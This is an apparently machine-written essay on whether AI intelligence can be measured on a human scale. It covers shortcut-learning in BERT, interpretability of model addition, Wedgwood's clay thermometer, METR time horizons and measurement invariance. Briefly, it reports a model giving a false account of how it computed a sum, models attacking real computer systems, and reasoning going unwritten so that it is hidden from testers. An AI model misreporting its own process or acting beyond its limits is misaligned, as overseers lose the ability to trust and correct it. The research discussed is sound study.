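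Some philosophers would repair the definition by excluding systems that rely on brute storage. Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition require a system to give sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search, and David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed requiring the program to be of reasonable size. Block points out that a condition on how the system searches is a condition on its internal processing, so anyone who adds such a condition has accepted his conclusion.

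McDermott doubts that Block's table would be unintelligent. Programmers often speed up a program by working out results in advance and storing them. If someone did this automatically to an intelligent program until it had stored every conversation, the result would be a table like Block's. McDermott thinks we should then credit the table with whatever mental states we credited to the original program. He says we go wrong by looking at the trivial lookup procedure and ignoring the table. His argument weakens Block's claim that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, but it gives little support to the idea that only behaviour matters, because it rests on the table's relation to a program that did more than look things up. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami argues more directly that the machine's own linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right,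 Block never described a system that behaves intelligently without being intelligent.

Block says that by "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Claims about superhuman AI are usually comparative. His argument does not refute a task claim, because someone could agree that the machine has no reason and still say that it holds better conversations than most people. A scalar claim is harder to defend, because a system with no intelligence cannot have more of it than a person, unless "intelligence" is only a name for performance, as it is for Legg and Hutter.

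### Competence and performance

In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, what they do with it when tired, distracted or short of memory. Nobody can follow a million-word sentence, but Chomsky thinks the limit comes from memory and boredom, and that our grasp of grammar would extend to sentences of any length.

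A system can perform below its competence, or it can appear to have a competence it lacks. Better elicitation helps only with the first problem.

A task from developmental psychology shows how different processes can produce equal scores. A child sees weights hanging at various distances from the centre on both arms of a balance, and predicts which side will go down. In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Siegler found that children tend to follow one of a few rules. Suppose a test has twenty problems in which one side has more weight and the other has its weight further out. The heavier side goes down in ten of them and up in the other ten. Anna looks only at weight, so she always picks the heavier side and gets ten right. Ben knows that distance matters too but can't combine the two, so he guesses and also gets about ten right. Their scores are about the same, although Ben understands more.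 If the test had only the ten problems where the heavier side goes down, Anna would score ten and Ben about five, and the test would wrongly rank Anna higher.

Anna and Ben differ at Marr's second level, in the steps they take from the question to the answer. A psychologist could detect this from their answers alone, because all Anna's mistakes fall on one kind of problem. But someone had to think of the rules before anyone could interpret the pattern.

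Claims about competence also assume that the mind can be divided into parts. To say that a person could understand longer sentences with more memory, we have to treat memory and the understanding of language as separable. Block notes that this might be false, since memory could be so bound up with language that it makes no sense to imagine increasing one without changing the other. The same doubt applies to language models, whose parameters store facts and procedures together. If a model fails at a long sum, we can say that it is able to add but ran out of working space only if that ability and the working space are separate in the model.

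### The word "not"

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao examined the surprisingly high score of BERT, a language model from Google, on a test of informal argument. Each question gives a claim, a reason, and two possible assumptions, and the test-taker picks the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best score was 77%, only three points below the average for people without training in the task.

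Niven and Kao suspected that BERT was not following the arguments. They found that in 64% of the questions, the word "not" appeared in just one of the two assumptions, and that this assumption was correct 61% of the time. Other words were similarly predictive. They then trained BERT on the assumptions alone, with the claim and the reason removed. Nobody could reason their way to the right answer from the assumptions alone, but BERT still reached 71% accuracy.

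Finally, they added a second version of each question, with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that the words in the assumptions pointed to right and wrong answers equally often. BERT's best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

BERT's original 77% was a real score, and BERT would have scored about as well on new questions with the same pattern of words. But the score didn't measure skill at argument, or show that BERT was nearly as good as people at that skill. Niven and Kao didn't need to look inside the network to show this. They formed a hypothesis about BERT's process and tested it by changing the questions. A defender of behavioural definitions can fairly say that Niven and Kao replaced a bad behavioural test with a better one. But a researcher who cared only about the total score would have had no reason to design the better test, which came from asking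 how BERT got its answers.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computation directly, and addition is one of their best-understood cases. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, answers questions such as 36 + 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something recognizable, and tracked how some features activate others.

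Some features respond to the rough size of each number, and others to its last digit. The model then works along two paths at once. On one, it combines the rough sizes to estimate that the total is near 92. On the other, features that act like an entry in a memorized addition table give a total ending in 5 for numbers ending in 6 and 9. The model combines these results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got this correct answer, it wrongly said it had used the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

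Other researchers have found a similar division of labour. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports that one type of component mainly estimates the size of the answer, while another mainly works out remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), describe how three mid-sized models could do this. The models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. A number's height gives its size, and its position around the circle gives a remainder. On a clock face with ten hours, adding 9 to 6 means moving forward 9 hours from 6, past the top, to 5. The researchers call this the "Clock" algorithm. It isn't obvious whether a table entry and a turn of a clock are two mechanisms or two descriptions of one, and the studies used different models.

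Knowing the mechanism suggests where to look for mistakes. The numbers ending in 5 near the estimate are 85, 95 and 105, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the right answer. If it were off by a little more than that, as it might be for longer numbers, the answer would be wrong by exactly ten.

A much smaller model provides a clearer case. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes earlier work by Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez, who studied the internal workings of a model that adds five-digit numbers. It failed on rare sums such as 77778 + 22222, where the 1 carried from the last column has to pass through all the others. About one in 22,000 random sums needs a carry this long. A test of a thousand random sums would have roughly a 4% chance of including at least one, so the model could easily get a perfect score. Someone who knew how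 the model handled carrying could write down a failing sum immediately.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

Addition is a narrow skill, but researchers have also traced short chains of inference. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas that became active as the model worked out the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is close to the kind of experiment the causal account requires, because changing one inner state changed the answer as expected. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

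Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) have since described a refinement of the Jacobian lens in *Circuits Updates*. The lens is a way of reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their tests, the refined version recovered the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they call the result preliminary.

A complete account of how AI models work is still far off. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) acknowledges that this has proved difficult and says the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within about eighteen months. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic uses monitors based on it, although they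 are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

These decisions make it unwise to count on a mechanistic theory arriving soon, though they don't show that one is impossible. Urgency was a large part of Lindsey's reasoning, since models had attacked real computer systems and someone had to find out why. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so testers who rely on written reasoning will see less of how the model got its answer.

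### Do language models have inner abilities?

Freiesleben thinks the causal account is wrong for language models. He allows that in people it is at least plausible that reasoning corresponds to something in the brain or the mind. But he finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways we associate with reasoning. Behaviour alone is weak evidence for such an attribute, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who says it exists.

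A realist, who holds that the ability really exists, might point to interpretability research. Freiesleben replies that its successes concern narrow abilities such as addition, or concepts such as Paris and the Golden Gate Bridge, and that nobody has found a reliable link between a model's internal structure and anything as broad as reasoning. The Dallas experiment goes a little further because it shows a model using the result of one inference in another, but reasoning covers far more than looking up a state and then its capital.

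The realist could instead say that the ability is the behaviour. Freiesleben thinks this abandons the causal account, because behaviours don't generally cause one another. A model that does well on questions about other people's beliefs may also do well on logic puzzles, but the first success does not produce the second. This leaves a set of correlations, which is the nomological network he prefers. He would also keep using ability words for models before anyone finds the causes, because they help describe and predict what models do.

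Borsboom's distinction between validity and validation gives the realist a better answer. If nobody has shown that reasoning exists in language models, we don't know whether our reasoning tests are valid for them, but that doesn't mean we need a less demanding idea of validity. A test can also be useful without measuring anything in Borsboom's sense. An insurer may predict accidents from a driver's postcode, even though a postcode doesn't measure driving skill. People who only want to know which model will make fewer mistakes can also rely on prediction, and some researchers already forecast a model's success or failure from its internal activity. The claim that a model has more reasoning ability than a person goes beyond prediction, and it is hard to see how it could be true if the ability did not exist.

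The realist also doesn't have to find a part of the network that does the reasoning, because Borsboom's condition concerns only differences between test-takers. That makes the condition easier to meet but harder to test by examining the internals of a single model.

In practice, both sides would begin with the same check. Freiesleben accepts that correlations fall short of Borsboom's standard, but adds that if the causes exist, they should produce the correlations the network predicts. A test that fails that check would therefore be suspect on either account. If a test passed, Freiesleben would be willing to say that it measures reasoning, relative to that network, but Borsboom would still want to know what produced the scores.

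### Rejecting a score with partial knowledge

In 2016, officials at the cyclo-cross world championships found a motor hidden in a competitor's bicycle. They didn't need a theory of what makes cyclists fast to know that her results were invalid. Niven and Kao knew almost nothing about how BERT worked, but one fact about what it relied on was enough to discredit its score as evidence of skill at argument. A single fact can be enough because a claim to have measured an ability fails if any important step between the ability and the score is missing.

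Confirming that a score reflects ability rather than shortcuts takes much more evidence. If researchers find no shortcuts, how much that result shows depends on how thoroughly they searched, and they can still explain only a small part of what happens inside large models. A full mechanistic theory would remove the doubt, but it may not be necessary. Testers could rule out the most likely shortcuts one by one, as physicists rule out sources of error without having to explain everything in the laboratory.

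Evaluators who knew part of a model's mechanism would still have to decide which processes count as shortcuts. Cycling has rules against motors, but there are no agreed rules about how to add 36 and 59. Suppose the model estimates the sum and works out the last digit separately. That is a good method if the question is whether the model can add. It looks more like a trick if the test is meant to show that the model has learned the general procedure, which works for numbers of any length. Even partial knowledge of the mechanism is therefore useful only to someone who has already said, at least roughly, what the test should measure.

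## Whether a scale can be extended above the human range

A test may measure reasoning well in people and still fail on a system that outdoes all of them, because nobody could check the test at that level. The physicist Bridgman had the same problem when he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. His gauges failed, and he had to devise new measures as he kept breaking his own records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff". He warned that because numbers go on for ever, we tend to assume that any quantity we attach them to does too, which makes the problem easy to overlook.

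### Wedgwood's clay thermometer

The English potter Josiah Wedgwood met the problem in the 1780s. He wanted to know how hot his kilns were, but mercury boils at 675°F and the glass of a thermometer melts. He noticed that clay shrinks more when it is fired in a hotter kiln. Chaldecott's *Josiah Wedgwood (1730-95)* describes the instrument Wedgwood built on this principle. He fired clay cylinders half an inch across, let them cool, and slid each one along a channel that narrowed from 0.5 to 0.3 inches. The further a piece went before it stuck, the hotter the kiln had been. A scale of 240 degrees ran along the channel. Silver melted at 28 degrees on this scale and cast iron at 130.

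Embleton (2023) reports that Wedgwood told the Royal Society the instrument had met his expectations in his own factories. A potter who wants to repeat a successful firing needs only the same reading as last time. Other people wanted to know what his degrees meant in Fahrenheit, but the two scales did not overlap, because mercury boils well before clay gets hot enough to give a reading. Wedgwood connected them with a block of silver, which expands steadily enough to track from the temperature of cool water up to red heat.

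He first warmed the silver from 50°F to 212°F, and it expanded by 8 divisions on a second gauge, or about 20°F per division. Then he put silver and clay together in an oven at two temperatures. The silver reading rose from 66 divisions to 92, and the clay reading from 2.25 degrees to 6.25. If a division of silver still equaled 20°F, the 26 extra divisions came to 520°F, so each of the 4 extra clay degrees equaled 130°F. By the same calculation, the clay scale started at 1,077.5°F. At its hottest, his air-furnace gave a clay reading of 160, which converts to 1,077.5 + 160 × 130, or about 21,877°F, more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun.

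His melting points, in degrees Fahrenheit, were also far too high:

| Metal | Wedgwood (1780s) | Daniell (1830) | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 4,717 | 1,873 | 1,763 |
| Copper | 4,587 | 1,996 | 1,984 |
| Gold | 5,237 | 2,016 | 1,948 |

Wedgwood even got the order wrong, giving copper the lowest melting point of the three when it has the highest. He had checked his conversion over 4 clay degrees and then applied it to 160. Clay does not shrink in proportion to temperature, and it shrinks more the longer it stays in the kiln. Silver expands faster when it is very hot. Chaldecott points out that nobody in Wedgwood's time could have demonstrated any of this.

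### Finding the error without a theory

The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected to Wedgwood's figures using what metalworkers already knew. Silver melts very soon after it turns bright red. By Wedgwood's figures, it would have to get more than 3,600 degrees hotter in that time, and nobody had seen the fire burn nearly enough extra fuel for that. Daniell also noted that iron is ready for welding when it is just beginning to melt, but Wedgwood had put the melting point of cast iron about 5,000 degrees above the welding heat. These objections need only rough causal knowledge, such as that more heat takes more fuel.

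People also compared methods. Between 1827 and 1836, Daniell put the melting point of silver at 1,873°F by measuring how much a platinum bar expanded, James Prinsep put it at 1,830°F using alloys that melt at different temperatures, and Claude Pouillet put it at 1,832°F using the electric current from a heated junction of two metals. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Hasok Chang's book of the same name, reports Chang's view that each rival standard was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. For example, nobody had shown that platinum expands evenly at such heats. The main strength of these methods was that they agreed with one another. Some of that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Prinsep and Pouillet both calibrated their methods against air thermometers. Daniell's method was more independent, and it gave nearly the same answer.

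Chang concludes from this history that a new way of measuring should fit whatever people already know about the new range and agree with the old way wherever both work. If it does, he thinks scientists can extend a concept into the new range before they have a theory of it. The physicist R. B. Lindsay and the philosopher Donald Gillies held that only a theory can join two scales, because two methods might agree by coincidence while measuring different things. Chang replies that ordinary actions already join them. We heat a piece of iron from everyday temperatures to furnace temperatures by leaving it in the fire, and it cools back down when we take it out.

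Chang seems right about how the error was discovered. But rough knowledge of fires and crucibles could never have shown whether silver melts at 1,873°F or 1,763°F, or whether a degree at the top of the scale is the same size as one at the bottom. Lindsay and Gillies have a stronger case on those two questions.

To extend an intelligence scale above the human range, we would have to check that old and new methods agree on questions that people and machines can both sometimes answer. Rough causal knowledge is harder to find, because nobody has experience of minds far above our own comparable to the centuries blacksmiths had spent handling white-hot iron before Wedgwood. We can still expect a system to do no worse with more time, and to manage the easier version of a problem if it can manage the harder one. A measure whose results contradicted either expectation would be suspect.

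### Ceiling effects

A test cannot separate the strongest test-takers if nearly everyone gets nearly everything right. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect, and AI researchers say that the benchmark has saturated. The item response model shows how much information is lost. Suppose the slope is 1 and two systems have abilities of 4 and 5. They succeed on 98.2% and 99.3% of questions with a difficulty of 0, and on 50% and 73% of questions with a difficulty of 4. The expected gap is 23 questions on a test of 100 hard questions, but only about one on a test of 100 easy ones, and chance could easily reverse a gap that small. It would take about 2,300 of the easy questions to separate the systems as reliably as 100 of the hard ones.

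The usual remedy is to write a harder test. After models saturated MMLU, a test of general knowledge, its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped write Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model at first scored 13.4%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the second test is clearly harder, but it is difficult to say by how much. An item response model can put both tests on one scale by using results from test-takers who attempt both. But if no person can answer any of the new questions correctly, people's scores are all zero whether the questions are slightly or vastly too hard for them. Difficulty then has to be estimated from machines' results alone.

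Suppose the best people get half the questions right on an old test, and machine A gets 98.2%. With a slope of 1, A is 4 units above them. On a new test, every person scores zero, A gets half the questions right and machine B gets 98.2%. The model puts B 4 units above A, and therefore 8 units above the best people.

The upper 4 units are not based on any correct human answers. They depend on the assumption that B is ahead of A in the same ability that puts A ahead of people, and that the formula still holds at that level. Machine A has the same role as Wedgwood's silver because it connects the two tests, so any peculiarity of A affects the result. The lower 4 units are also uncertain. If 1.7% of the answers in the old test's key were wrong, a perfect test-taker could expect to score at most 98.3%, so A's 98.2% would be almost perfect. Allowing for this would raise the gap between A and the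 best people from 4 units to about 6.9.

The order is much more reliable than the distances. If both tests measure the same ability, B is above A and A is above people, whatever the shape of the curve. Applying Bostrom's phrase "greatly exceeds" also requires knowing the distances.

### Ratings from contests

Chess players escape the ceiling by competing with one another, because the test gets harder as the opponents improve. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the usual rating system, in which a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. A player's expected share of the points is

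1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10⁻¹), or about 91%, and a player with an 800-point lead has one of about 99%. This is the item response formula with an opponent in place of a question, so nobody has to write harder questions or know the best move. Players who have never met can also be compared through shared opponents, just as AI models can be compared through shared benchmarks.

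Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any person, 2,882, in 2014, and the best chess programs are rated above 3,600 on lists of programs. But people's ratings come almost entirely from games against people, and programs' ratings come from games against programs. Adding 200 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs. Only games between people and programs can determine the gap between the two groups, and strong players have played hardly any serious games against programs since 2006, when Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

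New matches would be of limited help. If a grandmaster plays a program 50 times and manages a single draw, the grandmaster scores 1%, which implies a rating gap of about 798 points. A second draw would reduce the gap to about 676, so one lucky draw can move the estimate by more than 120 points. If the grandmaster loses every game, the formula gives no finite answer.

The game itself also limits how high ratings can go, since two flawless players would presumably always draw. The best programs already draw so often from the normal starting position that organizers make them begin from unbalanced ones. Even without a precise rating, the evidence that these programs play the game better than people is about as strong as evidence gets.

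### Human working time as a unit

Most work has no opponent and no final score, so METR, the evaluation group mentioned earlier, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for a set of 228 software tasks. Professional engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each system's results:

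log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time).

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. α is higher for more capable systems, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the time a task takes a human when the system has an even chance of succeeding at it. The log-odds are zero at the horizon, so log₂(horizon) = α/β. If α is 7, β is 1 and times are in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes.

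GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon of about two hours therefore does not mean that a system has an even chance at every two-hour task. The engineers averaged about five years' experience but knew nothing about the particular project, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers.

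In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. This length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

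The full title of the November report adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and METR had lacked enough hard tasks all year. When METR (2026) released an enlarged set of tasks in January, the newest models already failed relatively few of them. Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, for which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the times humans need for them as estimates.

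Nguyen and Fithian found that METR had already used expert estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks, which lacked valid human timings, often because too few people had succeeded. Counting only successful attempts also makes hard tasks look shorter. Suppose two engineers finish a task in 8 hours and two others give up after 20. METR's method gives a human time of 8 hours, but if the other two had continued until they finished, the geometric mean would have been at least 12.6 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the rate of progress is better established than the current level.

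A task has a measured human time only if someone has completed it, so a long time horizon does not by itself show that a system can do anything people can't. It can support a claim about speed, since METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. A claim about reliability would need the engineers' success rates on the same tasks.

If the trend continues, the horizon will also exceed the time one person could spend on a task. Starting from 40 hours, eleven doublings would take it past 80,000 hours, a full working life, in about 40 months. Evaluators could add up the hours of a large team, but METR wants tasks that don't easily divide into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

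METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount, much as Wedgwood assumed that clay shrinks in proportion to heat. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by allowing the relationship to curve, and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The assumption held up fairly well outside that range, but the longest tasks in the data took about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that longer ones will follow the same pattern.

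The researchers could check the curve because AI systems had attempted tasks of every length and the scoring did not depend on human time. Wedgwood had no such check. They also left out the conversion to human time and plotted each system's estimated ability directly. After rescaling, the abilities almost exactly matched METR's original horizons. Evaluators could continue such a scale past the last task a person can finish, but its numbers would no longer represent hours, and evaluators would again have to estimate difficulty from machines' performance alone.

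### Problems that nobody had solved

A scale can also be extended above the human range with questions that no person has answered, as long as someone can check the answers. Mathematics has many such questions, and AI systems settled several famous ones in 2026.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs. Squashing the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model proved that the maximum grows faster than he thought, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

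In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with top row *a*, *b* and bottom row *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas differ only in a sign, but mathematicians have a fast method for finding the determinant of a large table, and the proofs show that no comparable method exists for the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications it requires must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

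Results like these avoid some doubts about ordinary tests. No developer could have trained a model on the answers, because there were none. Shortcuts like the one Niven and Kao found in BERT aren't a concern either, because a valid proof settles the question however the model found it, so nobody needs a mechanistic theory to accept the result.

Each result supports a task claim against a high human standard, because the system did something that a whole field had failed to do for decades. Most tests compare a system with individuals who have a few hours. The results also support a limited domain claim, since they come from both geometry and the theory of computation, and other AI proofs in 2026 settled old questions in several more areas. Together they are good evidence that the best systems now surpass people at solving clearly stated open problems in much of mathematics.

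The case for mathematics as a whole is weaker. We hear about the problems a system solved, but usually not how many others it tried. A proof of somebody else's conjecture is also little evidence of skill at choosing questions or inventing new concepts. A profile claim would need results on abilities such as vision and social understanding, which these proofs don't test. The proofs don't support a scalar claim either, because they provide neither a single quantity nor a way to combine different abilities into one.

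A problem that people have not solved may still be one they can solve. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem in about 1637, and it was still unproved in 1990. If a machine had proved it that year, many people would have said that the machine had done something beyond human ability, but Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994.

A problem may stay open because it is extremely hard, because few people have worked on it, or because they have been looking in the wrong direction. Mathematicians who believe a conjecture, for example, tend to look for a proof and may spend little time on constructions that would refute it. In principle, a person with unlimited time could list every possible proof in order of length and check each one, so "humans could not solve it" means little without a limit on time and effort. The VP ≠ VNP proofs show that people had not solved the problem by November 2026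 with the effort they had put into it.

To turn that into a distance above the human range, we would need to know how much longer people would have taken. METR has the same problem with a task that no engineer has finished, since experts can only guess how long it would take. In 1990, people had been failing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years, and they needed four more.

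## Whether humans and AI systems can share one scale

The calculation that put machine A four units above the best people used the same difficulty for each question for both people and machines. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance and have long checked it between groups of people. Borsboom and Molenaar (2015), in *Psychometrics*, describe an IQ test whose general knowledge questions draw on one culture. People from other cultures find those questions harder, however intelligent they are, so the test understates their intelligence.

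The psychometrician William Meredith stated the condition formally in 1993:

P(response | ability, group) = P(response | ability).

The bar means "given". Once we know a test-taker's ability, learning whether it is a person or a machine should not change our prediction of its answer. One group can still be more able than the other.

Suppose a test has two questions, both with a slope of 1. A person with an ability of 1 and a machine with an ability of 0 take it. The second question is hard for people but easy for machines, perhaps because the training data contained thousands like it.

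| Chance of success | Person (ability 1) | Machine (ability 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 (difficulty 0 for both) | 73% | 50% |
| Question 2 (difficulty 2 for people, −2 for machines) | 27% | 88% |
| Expected marks out of 2 | 1.00 | 1.38 |

The machine can score higher on average even though the person has more ability. Dropping question 2 would rank them correctly, but a real examiner doesn't know their abilities beforehand. The usual method is to compare people and machines that did equally well on the rest of the test. If the machines do much better on one question, that question probably favours them.

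This only finds questions that don't fit the pattern of the others. If training made every question 2 units easier for machines, their answers would look the same as if they had 2 more units of ability, because the formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the test, such as what the machine saw in training or how it reaches its answers.

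### Students and chatbots on the same exams

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues applied this method to two real exams. One was a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 high school students. The other was the 40 quantitative questions of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took each exam 20 times.

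The researchers found ten questions in each exam that worked differently for people and chatbots. To check for false alarms, they replaced the chatbots with random groups of people 50 times. The method then flagged nothing on the entrance exam and was unreliable on only a few chemistry questions, including one of the original ten.

Their question-by-question chemistry results give these averages:

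| Chemistry questions | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 71% | 76% |
| Four that favoured chatbots | 46% | 89% |
| Four that favoured students | 87% | 49% |

The four questions that favoured chatbots mostly required applying definite rules, such as the conservation of matter. The four that favoured students involved diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. An examiner could make either group look much better by writing more questions of the kind that favours it.

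Three of the six chatbots dated from 2024, and developers have since replaced all six. The researchers acknowledge that the newer three may have seen some of the questions in training. Later models may well read diagrams better, which would raise their scores but wouldn't show that the questions now work the same way for humans and chatbots.

People and machines only partly agree on which questions are hard, which makes a shared scale harder to defend. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) tested two models 50 times on each question and found correlations of −0.40 and −0.58 between a question's difficulty for people and a model's success. Even the stronger correlation leaves about two-thirds of the variation in the model's success unexplained. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.34 between how hard 2,000 mathematics problems were for 35 models and how hard people had rated them.

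One response is to use several scales. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) describes an item response model that rates both people and AI systems on several skills, because a single dimension is too limiting for telling them apart. The model included 155 people and about 70 AI systems, according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026).

Invariance can fail even when every test-taker is a language model. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that an average of 48% of the questions in one mathematics benchmark and 32% of those in MMLU worked differently after translation from English. A human score from an English test may therefore be a poor standard for a model that took the test in Swahili.

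### When a test measures something else in machines

The clearest failures come from personality tests. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 language models a questionnaire that 20,993 people had answered. To measure neuroticism, the questionnaire includes statements that indicate the trait, such as "I worry about things", and others that indicate its opposite, such as "I keep my cool". People who agreed with one kind tended to disagree with the other (correlation −0.82), but models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other as well (+0.68).

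The same questions can measure different things in people and AI models. Across the five traits tested by a personality questionnaire, a tendency to favour one end of the answer scale explained 81–90% of the variation between models, but only 9–16% of the variation between people. The questionnaire therefore mostly measured this tendency in models and personality in people. Ability tests may not fail as badly, because questions with right answers leave less room for the tendency.

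Some evidence points the other way. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that when models imitate particular people, their answers often group into the same five traits as human answers, sometimes after researchers remove a few questions. This similar grouping is the weakest form of invariance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains that comparing the average levels of two groups requires a stronger form. Each question must have the same factor loading in both groups, and people and machines with the same level of the trait must give the same answer on average.

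### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". An intelligence can be familiar outwardly, if it acts as we do, or inwardly, if it works as we do. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but even an octopus shares our need to find food and mates. An AI system did not evolve, and its goals come from its makers, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we should expect combinations of strength and weakness that we would rarely see in a person.

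One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is an image classifier, a program that labels pictures. It may recognize objects in a huge range of conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. On a single scale of intelligence, an error that no person would make seems to put the program far below us. They reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as evidence that we lack general intelligence. Likewise, they argue that a high score on an IQ test doesn't justify assuming that a machine has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

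Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to reducing intelligence to a single score. Calculating one requires dividing thinking into kinds of task, deciding how much each kind counts, and choosing a formula to combine the results. They see no principled way to do this because there are so many possible goals and environments. Legg and Hutter's universal formula had a similar problem, since its ranking depended on the choice of reference machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people naturally favour tasks they can do. For example, an animal that could detect electrical fields in water might count that ability as part of intelligence, though we usually don't.

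A score can be arbitrary. Suppose a person scores 60 on each of three abilities and a system scores 95, 90 and 20.

| Weights | Person | System |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60 | 68.3 |
| 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 60 | 49 |

The system wins when all three abilities have equal weights, and many other weightings give the same result. If the first two abilities have equal weights, the person wins only when the third has more than about 45% of the total. People who agreed that the third deserved between 10% and 30% would therefore all put the system ahead, though its lead could be anywhere from 11 to 25 points.

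They would also have to agree on a formula. The geometric mean, one of the averages Fourati used to penalize weaknesses, gives the system 55.5 and the person 60 when the weights are equal.

So the exact score is arbitrary, but the ranking is not if all the reasonable weights and formulas produce the same one. An employer who needs a translator can rule out most weightings, such as those that emphasize spatial reasoning, which the job hardly requires. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest for intelligence in general, where no particular purpose limits the choice of weights.

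### Dominance

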